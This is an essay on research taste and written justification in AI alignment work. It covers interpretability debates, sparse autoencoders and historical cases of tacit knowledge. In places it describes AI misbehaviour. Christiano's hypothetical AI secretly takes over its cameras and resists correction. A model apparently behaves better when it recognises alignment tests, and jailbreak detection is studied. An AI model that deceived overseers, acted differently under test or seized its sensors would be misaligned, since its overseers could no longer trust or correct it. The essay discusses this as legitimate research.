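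### What stays unsaid

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses "taste" for much more than choosing problems. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he also applies it to noticing which odd results deserve a closer look, designing experiments that distinguish between two explanations, and finding the claim worth writing up.

Nanda breaks research taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is exciting or dull. The conceptual framework is what the researcher knows about her subject, such as how a language model processes text and what each technique can reveal about the model. The strategic picture is her understanding of which problems matter and what people have already tried. Conviction is the confidence that keeps her going when experiments fail.

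Of these parts of research taste, only intuition is especially hard to put into words. A researcher could write down much of her framework and strategic picture, and Nanda says the framework can explain a gut feeling or override it. Nanda also hopes that a researcher who thinks about the strategic picture for long enough will start to feel excited by the problems that matter. Her excitement would then come partly from reasons she once worked through step by step, and she might be able to recover them if asked.

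The theorist Paul Christiano turned much of his judgment into a procedure. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he proposes a way of training an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule out the proposal. Suppose an AI predicts what its cameras will show under each of several plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans they would rate highly. If it understands the world better than they do, it could find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and makes them show something wonderful. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, but it contradicted nothing he knew about the world, so he looked for another method.

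The procedure still depends on judgment in two places. First, as a reviewer points out in the comments on the post, the standards for a plausible failure story and for a doomed proposal are judgment calls. Second, researchers must decide whether to look for a method that works even in the worst case, which might be impossible. Christiano gave practical reasons for trying, such as that it is quicker to think of one failure story than to find out how an algorithm behaves in practice. But he put the chance of finding a method that seems to work at 25–50%, and said his optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He then listed those intuitions, so other people can argue with them. One was that theorists can surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't.

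In a 2024 interview, Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described two ways he picks projects. Working top-down, he starts with a problem and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he notices something that seems to work and follows it, sometimes before he knows what it would be useful for. He once woke up with an idea for testing situational awareness, which includes whether a model knows it is being trained or tested. He knew other researchers cared about the subject but hadn't read much about it himself, and he tried his question on some models.

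Perez says that his intuitions about alignment are not particularly strong, and that it helps to have colleagues who gravitate towards interesting problems. Some of what looks like one researcher's taste may therefore belong to the group around her, much like Collins's collective tacit knowledge. If so, she would also share the group's mistakes.

### Learning from little data

Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network, which starts with poor settings and improves with examples, but researchers get few of them. A researcher can get an answer from an experiment within hours or days, so tactical taste improves fairly quickly. Strategic taste improves slowly because she may wait months or years to learn whether she chose a good project.

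Small differences in taste can matter a lot. *A model of research skill* (L Rudolf L, 2024), which draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, illustrates this with a four-step proof. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting all four steps right. At 60% per step, the chance falls to 13%.

Real feedback is slow, so most of the advice is about finding substitutes for it. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. Researchers can also compare their expectations with the results when another team publishes an idea they had. Olah also recommends interviewing other researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions their contemporaries ignored. Nanda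 adds that researchers should predict their mentor's answer before asking for it. L Rudolf L estimates that a mentor can give feedback on ten ideas in an hour, while one big experiment might take a month, which makes the mentor about 7,000 times faster.

A student who practises this way learns to predict her mentor. That is probably fine for tactical taste, because an experienced mentor has seen many experiments succeed or fail. But no mentor has yet seen whether a line of alignment research made vastly more capable AI safer. A mentor's view of which problems matter is therefore partly a guess, though the student may learn it 7,000 times faster this way.

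Some researchers who replied to Olah distrusted mentors. Christian Szegedy blamed most of his research errors on listening to criticism from respected mentors, and said that most of his "cool stuff" came from ideas everybody had dismissed at first. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now.

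### Checking a choice

Nanda warns that researchers' intuitions are poorly calibrated, and that people generally feel conviction long before their intuitions are any good. One remedy is to write down predictions and review them later. Nanda (2025), in *My research process*, also recommends stopping at least once a day, and for longer once a week, to ask whether the current work is still the best use of time. Researchers should look for the quickest and crudest experiment that would reveal a doomed direction.

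Perez relies more on feedback from other people. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue. He also writes two-page documents that describe a problem, why it matters, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. He says the most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful.

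Perez gives his reasons after he has some evidence but before he has spent much time. This answers one objection to asking for reasons in advance, that researchers must give them when they know least. But the method depends on quick experiments. Perez treats a month of preparation before the first experiment as a red flag, though he concedes that some ideas are worth it, perhaps including training language models on human feedback, which is now standard. Researchers in agent foundations may have no one-day experiment to run.

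One reader of the interview said the bottom-up method would produce very mediocre projects that reliably led to publications but that somebody else would probably have done anyway. Perez guessed that the two of them disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. Quick feedback on individual experiments can't settle that question, because it concerns the whole field.

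Christiano checks his failure stories by filling in the details. One story contradicted itself, because an AI cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer it is running on. He changed the story to avoid the contradiction, and the alignment problem it described remained. Publishing the method let other people check it too. Two readers objected when Christiano called deliberate deception by an AI an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". He still felt fine about the statement but reworded it for clarity. Like McCall, he listened to the challenge and kept his research direction.

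### When to drop a problem

Hamming thought that scientists should make a significant shift within their field about every seven years, because they use up their ideas. He stopped reading papers on error-correcting codes so that he couldn't coast on his reputation. He would even have given management the right to force a change after ten years.

To counter getting too attached to a problem, Olah suggests that researchers spend a week or two listing the most promising alternatives, then ask which problem they would choose if they were starting from scratch. He suggests repeating this every year or two.

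Perez describes a similar trap, in which a project makes some progress but not fast enough. Continuing always looks useful compared with doing nothing, so he compares it with the best alternative. He once had contractors writing test questions to find out whether models would say they seek power. Each round took about a week, and the work was only a side project. One weekend he tried having a language model write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a set of working tests. He dropped his main project to pursue them.

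Christiano drops a proposal as soon as he finds a convincing failure story. If every proposal fails and he can't think of a new one, he tries to explain why alignment could be impossible, and he would count a good explanation as a kind of victory.

These researchers leave a problem because they have run out of ideas, made slow progress, found something better or spotted a flaw. None of them waits for evidence that the work failed to make advanced AI safer, since that evidence may come too late to help. The closest substitute for that evidence is an argument, such as one of Christiano's failure stories or a colleague's comment that Perez's project wouldn't matter even if it succeeded. A colleague can say this only if Perez has explained the project's purpose.

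### Rules for an intuition

People who describe research taste as an intuition often publish advice on it too. The LessWrong entry *Research Taste*, which defines taste as an intuition, lists 30 posts, many of them advice on how to do research. L Rudolf L calls taste largely intuitive but explains how to acquire it faster. The essay *Two rules for good research taste* describes taste as "deeply personal" but also warns everyone against being drawn in by methods with attractive equations. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, recommends essays by Christiano, Nanda and Perez to people taking its course.

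Many of the rules are about how to practice, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. A researcher who asks a mentor to rate ten ideas may improve their judgment without putting any of it into words, just as a practice schedule can improve a pianist's playing.

Other rules exclude bad problems, such as those the researcher has no way to attack or those that need a month of preparation. Researchers give less advice on how to choose among the many problems that remain. Carlini (2024), in *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, describes keeping a single file of ideas for papers and starting each new project by picking whichever idea seems most interesting, exciting, important, "or whatever I'm looking for at the moment". Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, gives detailed instructions for running experiments but says that choosing a project is a separate subject. When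 he weights the skills he looks for in collaborators, he gives 70% to getting ideas to work quickly and 10% to high-level direction, partly because he often sets the direction himself when he works with junior researchers.

The rules for excluding problems also tend to depend on a word that each reader has to interpret, so two researchers could follow all of this advice and still reject each other's projects. Hamming asks for a "reasonable" attack, and Christiano's failure stories have to be "plausible". Dane Sherburn's list in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023) starts by requiring a "believable" story in which the project reduces the risk from AI.

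The published rules therefore mostly cover peripheral parts of the skill, but they may still be very useful. Hamming thought that the average scientist spends almost all her time on problems she doesn't believe are important. If he was right, a simple rule against this would improve most people's choices, even if it couldn't help anyone choose between two good problems. Examples can also convey some of what the rules leave out. Working through Christiano's failure stories gives a reader a much better idea of what he means by "plausible" than the word alone could.

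None of these authors reports comparing researchers who followed the rules with researchers who didn't. Olah reports only his impression that his taste has improved and that he has occasionally helped someone else with the exercises.

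## The case for stated reasons in alignment research

Perez and Olah recommend explaining a choice of problem mainly because it helps the researcher. A more demanding view is that alignment researchers owe other people an explanation, since other people will fund the work and suffer if it fails. Each of the four main arguments for this view depends on a premise that a defender of taste can dispute.

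### Finding mistakes

A colleague can check a stated theory of impact for weak steps, as in the hypothetical detector project, but has little to check when a researcher only has a feeling that a project is promising.

For example, Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments for how mechanistic interpretability might reduce the risk from AI in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. One was that a company could audit a finished model and deploy it only if it looked safe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that this lacked a convincing account of how it would succeed. He argued that a company with a safe model would have been fine without the audit, and that if the model is dangerous, the company holds it back but someone less careful releases another one. A year later Shah added that he had undersold the idea, because competitors who know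 that a company audits its models deeply may be less inclined to race against it. He could make these points only because Nanda had said what the audit was for.

The premise is that criticizing the reasons for choosing a problem reveals mistakes in the choice sooner than results would. This matters in alignment because the decisive result may be years away, and criticism is one of the few checks available in the meantime. A defender of taste can reply that good choices often come with bad explanations, so a critic who refutes the explanation may talk someone out of a good project. That presumably happens, but the objection would be stronger in a field with quick results, where experiments would catch the bad choices anyway.

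### Teaching newcomers

A newcomer has to choose a problem before she has much judgment of her own. If nobody has written down why some problems matter more than others, she will probably copy what is popular. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained about this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, were on interpretability. Segerie himself had taken up interpretability without asking many questions, as a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning.

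This argument assumes that people learn to choose better from stated reasons than from examples. Polanyi would reply that they learn by working beside someone who chooses well, and Collins's study of sapphire physicists supports this view. But according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so there can't have been enough experienced people to mentor everyone. Written reasons are still better than following the crowd, though they are a poor substitute for a good mentor, and a newcomer can learn to recite a theory of impact without being able to judge one.

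### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what one wants to be true. In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people need a justification that seems reasonable before they can believe what they want, and that their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use to build one. Someone can therefore reason this way sincerely.

Researchers have many motives for believing their current problem is important. They may have spent years on it, or it may suit the skills they already have, as interpretability suited Segerie's. Working on it may bring status. In the comments on a later post about interpretability, one critic blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a "genius worship culture". The work may also be fun. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle attractive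 enough to pull people away from more useful work. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team says that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques.

Unexplained taste can easily hide all of these motives, because a feeling that a problem matters may be indistinguishable from a feeling that it would be nice if it did. This favours stated reasons only if asking for them exposes the motive and doesn't just produce a better cover story. Kunda's account gives grounds for doubt, since clever people are good at constructing justifications. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a workshop session its author ran in 2023 on theories of impact for studying the insides of models. Many of the participants were already excited about this work, and the session was meant to help them think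 through what they were aiming for and why. Reasons that people collect after they are already excited may be sound, but they may also be rationalizations. Experiments on confabulation suggest a further problem, which is that people are often wrong about why they chose something.

The best remedy is probably a reader who doesn't share the motive. Other interpretability researchers would also like a colleague's interpretability project to be important, so she would do better to explain it to someone who works on regulation.

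### Comparing proposals

Written cases also give a funder something to compare when all her applicants say they have taste. This works only if better cases tend to describe better projects. A defender of taste will say that the quality of a case mostly reflects how well the applicant writes and how fashionable the topic is, and that the funder should look at applicants' past work instead. This is a serious objection, but newcomers have little past work to judge, and even experienced alignment researchers have no record of making vastly more capable AI safe.

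Nanda once asked a small discussion group to rate each argument on his list out of 10. The group gave its highest rating to the argument that interpretability would speed up other alignment research. Of the highly rated arguments, auditing a finished model was the most controversial. Nanda warned that these were off-the-cuff opinions that nobody should take seriously. Even so, a funder could use such an exercise to find where the judges disagree, and then ask about those disagreements.

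### Norms of explicit reasoning

These arguments have influenced how people in alignment write. In *Reasoning Transparency*, Muehlhauser (2017) explains what the funder Open Philanthropy looks for in a written analysis. Broadly, readers should be able to see what a conclusion rests on and how far to trust it. Muehlhauser says that science already has useful norms for this, such as methods sections, open data and registering a study's design in advance. But scientists often write little about how confident they are in each claim, and some cite entire books without giving a page number.

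This standard leaves room for taste. Muehlhauser acknowledges that his own tips rest partly on suspicion and experience. A researcher could similarly write that she expects a project to work, that her main reason is a hunch based on similar projects, and that she is 60% confident. Her readers can't inspect the hunch, but they know she is relying on one, and they can check later how often such hunches come true.

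In *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, the funder Open Philanthropy says it still hopes philanthropists will discuss their reasoning and mistakes in public. But it rejects the goal of explaining its thinking so fully that outsiders can critique every decision, because its mission is to give as effectively as it can.

Asking for a theory of impact applies the same idea to choosing research. This is now so common that *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, includes a "Theory of Change" entry for each research agenda. The entry can be as short as one sentence, and one is easy to write for almost anything, so it means little until somebody tries to refute it.

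### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a good test case for these arguments because its supporters wrote down their reasons, a critic went through them one by one, and a leading team later changed direction and explained why.

Nanda wrote the 2022 list in one to three hours, while working at Anthropic. It included predicting how future systems will behave, checking models for deception, giving regulators something to enforce, and learning new science from what a model knows. One entry asked whether anyone needed a theory of impact, since understanding these systems was bound to help somehow. Nanda presented the list as a collection of arguments he had heard, not as a defense of his own work, where so many reasons can look a bit like motivated reasoning. The list also met a need, since the person who chose the post for wider attention on the forum had long felt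 vaguely that interpretability should be useful but had recently found it surprisingly hard to say how.

Segerie answered nearly every item on the list in August 2023. His main objections were:

- Almost anything people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If DeepMind discovered that a language model was deceptive, Segerie thought, ordinary prompting would most likely be what revealed it.
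- Interpretability mostly explains surprising behaviour after someone has already observed it, so it is a poor way to predict what future systems will do.
- Listing everything a model represents and checking the list for danger would not work. A part of the network that responds to pictures of guns may show only that the model can recognize a gun.
- Interpretability might help people build more powerful AI, and it might give them a false sense of control.

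He didn't see how the interpretability work at DeepMind and OpenAI reduced risk more than other work they could be doing, and asked for "a written plan" of what they expected to achieve.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong reasoning for new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. But he agreed that, on Segerie's numbers, too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Shah also doubted that anyone could predict which tools the research would make possible. But he wanted more interpretability researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because this "keeps you honest". Someone who doesn't really understand the model will fail at the task. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

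The critique doesn't seem to have changed many minds at the time. One commenter read it to see whether it would talk him out of doing interpretability, and reported that it mostly hadn't. Such a general critique is hard to establish because, as *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out, it has to show that interpretability won't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures.

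### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda had by then moved to Google DeepMind, where his team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a combination of a few components, in the hope that each component will match a concept people can understand. The team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the original numbers and how few components it used. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn that much in the first half of 2024. The team could improve the score, but nobody knew what score would make the technique useful.

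The team then looked for uses for the technique. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda and Shah, tried to detect harmful requests from users. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful components to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's raw activity. For the hardest test, they used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.

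The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one component couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 components could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the team notice accidental differences between their datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do about as well at spotting such patterns.

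Smith and colleagues decided to give this research a lower priority. They called their own results disheartening but said the results would not have justified a pivot without the other evidence, including several negative results from other groups. Later work has strengthened their case. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

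In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts from a "North Star", a meaningful stepping stone towards making very capable AI go well, and a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on today's models. The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on existing alignment tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers took a pair of prompts, worked out how the model's internal activity differed between them, and subtracted the part associated with being tested. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The North Star in this example is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so.

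### Whether argument or experiment changed the team's mind

The team says it changed its approach because more capable models had made new experiments possible and ambitious interpretability had made disappointing progress. It now thinks the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach looks more useful.

The timing suggests that experiments mattered more than criticism. Shah, who worked at the same company, had recommended practical tasks in August 2023, but the team still spent the first months of 2024 improving a score it couldn't interpret. It now calls this a significant tactical error, and says that without proxy tasks it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about sparse autoencoders with any confidence.

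But someone first had to think of running those experiments. The team thanks Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were", and thanks nine others by name for making similar points earlier. Segerie is not among them, although his post was probably the best-known critique. Most plausibly, arguments slowly persuaded the team to test its work on practical tasks, and the results then persuaded it to change direction. This account rests only on the team's own recollection, and a research team would naturally prefer to remember following the evidence.

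Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought that the probing experiments didn't test the main claims about sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts, a detector built from a few of them might do no better than an ordinary probe. Nanda replied that his view rested on several failed applications, flaws in the technique itself, and the fact that the few successes seemed contrived. If the technique were as good as people had hoped, he said, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for it. His judgment is reasonable, but no single experiment settles it, and the team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. Nanda still had to rely on taste to decide what to conclude from the evidence, but because he gave his reasons, Marks could say where he disagreed.

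Segerie, who had made the most thorough argument, also changed his views, in the opposite direction. More than a year later, he reviewed his own post and gave each claim a rough probability of being right. He still thought its priorities were sound, but he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because experiments with sparse autoencoders had gone better than he expected. He also thought he had probably been wrong to worry that publishing interpretability research would do much to advance AI capabilities. Because he had stated his claims explicitly, it was easy to see which ones had failed.

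The new approach still requires judgment. The team says that curiosity-driven projects can be very effective but take more research taste, and recommends checking them after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. It makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which follows its curiosity and uses practical tasks mainly as a final check, because that team has been unusually successful. Researchers must also judge whether a proxy task is a good one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by task performance means only work that beats simpler methods survives, whether or not it produced any understanding.

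### Work that outsiders find hard to follow

Agent foundations would do badly by these standards. A researcher in this area has no proxy task. If a funder asks how her work will make AI safer, her honest answer may be that she expects it to show which questions are worth asking, but can't say what anyone will build with the answers.

Ngo defended this kind of work in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. His argument resembles Polanyi's about Einstein, but his examples are Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have foreseen what their theories would lead to. Ngo thinks that asking which work will produce results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. He also worried that younger researchers would not know what it would feel like to make progress towards understanding intelligence. The older generation had at least known this, though many of them have since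 given up on understanding it.

The defence is right that requiring a detailed chain of steps favours work close to existing methods. If alignment needs a new theory, a field that funded only projects with such a chain might never find it. But this doesn't mean that work without a theory of change tends to produce breakthroughs. Most of it may lead nowhere, and Ngo's examples don't help a funder identify the work that will succeed. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest, incremental work. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should ideally do undirected science, but expects too many people to choose it because researchers enjoy it. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of this work there should be.

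Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, also objected in the same discussion that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. Wei Dai doubted that largely nonverbal intuitions could involve enough reasoning to produce consistently good strategy in a fast-changing world. Ngo answered that AI researchers had originally tried to understand thinking, and that the trouble came when the field put this aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

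An agent foundations researcher who can't give a full theory of impact can still say what confuses her, why earlier attempts failed, what would count as progress and what would make her stop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Segerie's post, described what success would require in ambitious interpretability. People would have to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model, well enough to build a model that performs as if it had received 90% of the original's training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanations would fill at least 200,000 pages. He thought the field was very far from this, and anyone who disagreed had a specific claim to dispute. Only a few specialists may be able to judge a comparable statement about agent foundations, but that is much better than having no one who can.

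### Illegible reasons and illegible problems

People who defend such work sometimes call it illegible, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. A researcher's *reason* is illegible if other people can't follow or assess it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety *problem* illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that company leaders and policymakers may deploy the AI without realizing the problem is unsolved. They are unlikely to deploy it until someone solves the legible problems, which they can see are unsolved.

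Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. If leaders are waiting for a solution, finding one mainly lets them deploy very powerful AI sooner. This assumes that they would wait. If competition would push them to deploy anyway, solving a legible problem could prevent a disaster.

Either kind of illegibility can occur without the other. A researcher might work on stopping models from helping terrorists, a problem every policymaker understands, and have only a hunch that her method is the right one. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists problems that Wei Dai considers illegible, such as the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Wei Dai can give reasons for working on these problems, but it is difficult to get the people in charge to understand them.

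If leaders are overlooking a problem, somebody has to explain it to them, and Wei Dai has spent considerable effort trying. It would therefore be a mistake to cite Wei Dai in defence of keeping one's reasons private. One commenter on the same list argued that alignment work inside AI companies will almost by definition be on legible problems, but would make an exception for people "who can give reasons" why their work is not.

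The distinction matters for how a funder uses the reasons she receives. She may have the same blind spot as the policymakers, and if she funds only the cases that convince her, she will tend to reject illegible problems even when the applicant has explained them well. She could still ask for a written case, send it to a few people who know the subject, and fund some of the projects that they find sound but she doesn't understand.

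## What demands for written justification can cost a research organisation

Asking for reasons takes a few pages of writing from the researcher and a few hours from whoever reads them, but defenders of taste can argue that the greater harm comes later. If an organisation keeps asking for reasons that an outsider can check, its researchers may start choosing problems that are easy to justify. Newcomers may then learn to justify problems instead of learning to choose them, and after some years nobody there would have much judgment left about which problems to work on.

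The best-known version of this argument is about governments. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott tries to explain why so many large, well-meant state schemes have failed, starting with an example from forestry.

### The legible forest

In the eighteenth century, people living near a German forest got fodder, thatch, kindling, food and medicines from it. The state mostly wanted to know how much money the timber would bring in. From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed ways to find out. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and Beckmann used the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained,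 and foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

The tables left out nearly everything about the forest except its wood. This did no harm until the foresters remade the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. An inexperienced crew could look after such a forest by following a few rules.

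The first crop, which could take eighty years to grow, was a great success, but the second was much worse. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production within two or three generations. The first crop had apparently been living off rich soil built up by the old mixed forest, and the foresters had cleared away much of what kept that soil rich.

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that planners tend to leave out. People acquire it by practice, in situations that are similar but never identical. He argues that formal schemes depend on this knowledge even when their planners ignore it. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can nearly stop production by following the rules exactly.

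The same thing could happen in a laboratory. Suppose a director asks for a form listing each project's milestones, expected papers and contribution to safety. At first the form is only a record. Then she starts using it to allocate computing time, and her researchers start proposing projects that look good on it. Someone who notices an odd result doesn't pursue it because it doesn't belong to any milestone. The researchers learned to choose problems before the form existed, so the laboratory may even publish more for several years, and a two-year trial of the form would not reveal any harm.

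That delay makes the argument worrying but also hard to test, and an example from spruce forestry can't show that research judgment wears out as soil does. Scott's claim is also narrower than people sometimes assume. He says he is not making a blanket case against bureaucratic planning, and that the worst disasters required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. A researcher who dislikes one funder's form can apply to another, though this helps little if a single funder pays for most of her field.

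### The TEA laser

For the argument to apply to research, researchers must know important things that their documents leave out. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes a clear example. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved this problem by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them.

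Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories learned from visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. He traced twelve links by which the skill had spread, and four of them involved someone moving to another laboratory for a longer period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had already built a working laser. Scientists described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but hadn't built one, and both failed.

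Sometimes the written information hindered the work. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Collins estimates that working with another group would have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had meanwhile made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

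Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of this, because the laboratories also kept secrets. A member of the Canadian group said an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also warns that a new experimental technique probably suits his thesis unusually well.

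The study is strong evidence against the idea that a good enough manual can replace an experienced person, but much weaker evidence against funders asking why a project is worth doing. These scientists couldn't write down how to build the laser, but they could say what they wanted it for. Three of the seven laboratories mainly wanted the beam for other experiments. The knowledge they couldn't pass on in writing was about making the device work, which is closer to tactical taste. Strategic taste may be just as hard to write down, but the study doesn't test that.

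### Mervin Kelly's Bell Labs

An organisation that distrusts documents can send someone who understands the work to look at it. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, is the usual example. Mervin Kelly became its director of research in 1936 and its president in 1951, and *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975) describes how he managed it. Kelly had done research in physics and worked on vacuum tubes for years. He boasted that all four of the laboratory's presidents so far had doctoral-level training in science and had proved themselves in research. He spent time talking with people at the bench, and a year later he could remember everything they had shown him.

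Kelly expected people at the laboratory to obey him about the direction of technical programmes as well as their working hours. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, said that Kelly's push for devices useful to the telephone business helped lead him to design a structure that would have worked as such a device. Kelly also listened to reasons if people raised them at the right time. Estill Green, one of his vice presidents, learned never to oppose him while he was holding forth. Green would remark the next morning that Kelly might not be fully aware of some aspects of the matter, and Kelly generally changed his position at least a little.

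So people at Bell Labs did give reasons, but often in conversation with a manager who could follow them. This worked well when the manager was right. Pierce, who admired Kelly enormously, said that Kelly thought he could judge a man after a few moments of conversation and was sometimes mistaken. An earlier research director, H. D. Arnold, had reportedly kept Kelly himself in a junior management position for a long time because he distrusted Kelly's judgment. A written case would at least have given Kelly something to appeal to.

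Bell Labs also had unusually secure funding. In *Memories*, Noll (2015), drawing on his time as an engineer there in the 1960s, puts the cost of research at about 0.3 percent of the telephone system's revenues in the middle of that decade, and says that only about 6 percent of the laboratory's staff worked in its formal research area. In his view, the monopoly gave researchers the freedom to pursue long-term work, and this freedom became difficult to preserve on the same scale after the telephone system was broken up in 1984. When he studied the effects of the breakup for the National Science Foundation a few years later, he found that funding and staffing had held up, but he worried about the future. Anyone who blames accountants for the loss of freedom would have to separate their influence from the effects of new competition and repeated reorganisation.

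### Audits and paperwork

University research is a better place to look for the costs of accounting by project, because scientists there often have to apply for and report on each grant separately. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) describes a survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which American funding agencies and universities try to reduce paperwork. The Partnership asked 23,325 faculty members who led federally funded projects about their administrative tasks, and the 6,081 who replied (26 percent) reported a heavy burden. According to Loma Linda University's *FDP releases final version of the Faculty Burden survey* (2014), the Partnership ran a follow-up in early 2012 to find out how federal regulations and requirements affected research.

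People who resent paperwork are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true burden may be somewhat lighter than reported. A bigger problem is that a federal grant involves many tasks besides explaining why the research is worthwhile, such as accounting for the money and getting safety approvals. The surveys are therefore good evidence that project grants generate a lot of administration, but little evidence of how burdensome it is to write a page of reasons.

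Michael Power, who studies auditing at the London School of Economics, has argued that formal checking has spread through nearly every area of social and economic life since the early 1970s. He says auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect records and systems of control, and organisations then arrange their work so that it leaves good records. Power mentions a colleague, Paul Preston, who was due to spend the summer of 1996 reading documents from Britain's national assessment of university research instead of doing his own research. Written justification therefore also takes time from the people who have to read it, and the best readers are often good researchers.

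*There is no such thing as an audit society* disputes this diagnosis and attributes the success of Power's terms partly to how much he has written on the subject. The idea's popularity doesn't show that anyone has measured how much harm auditing does, and one professor's lost summer is only an anecdote.

### Farmers get a harvest

Scott's most persuasive examples of practical knowledge come from people who soon find out whether they were right. A farmer sees a harvest every year, and her family may go hungry if she chose badly. Scott calls practical success the "litmus test" of this kind of knowledge. He contrasts the peasant, who is "the immediate consumer of his own conclusions", with the research scientist, who doesn't have to take her own advice. The laser builders had a similar test, since they could see whether the laser worked. So did Kelly, whose group increased the life of telephone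 amplifier tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000.

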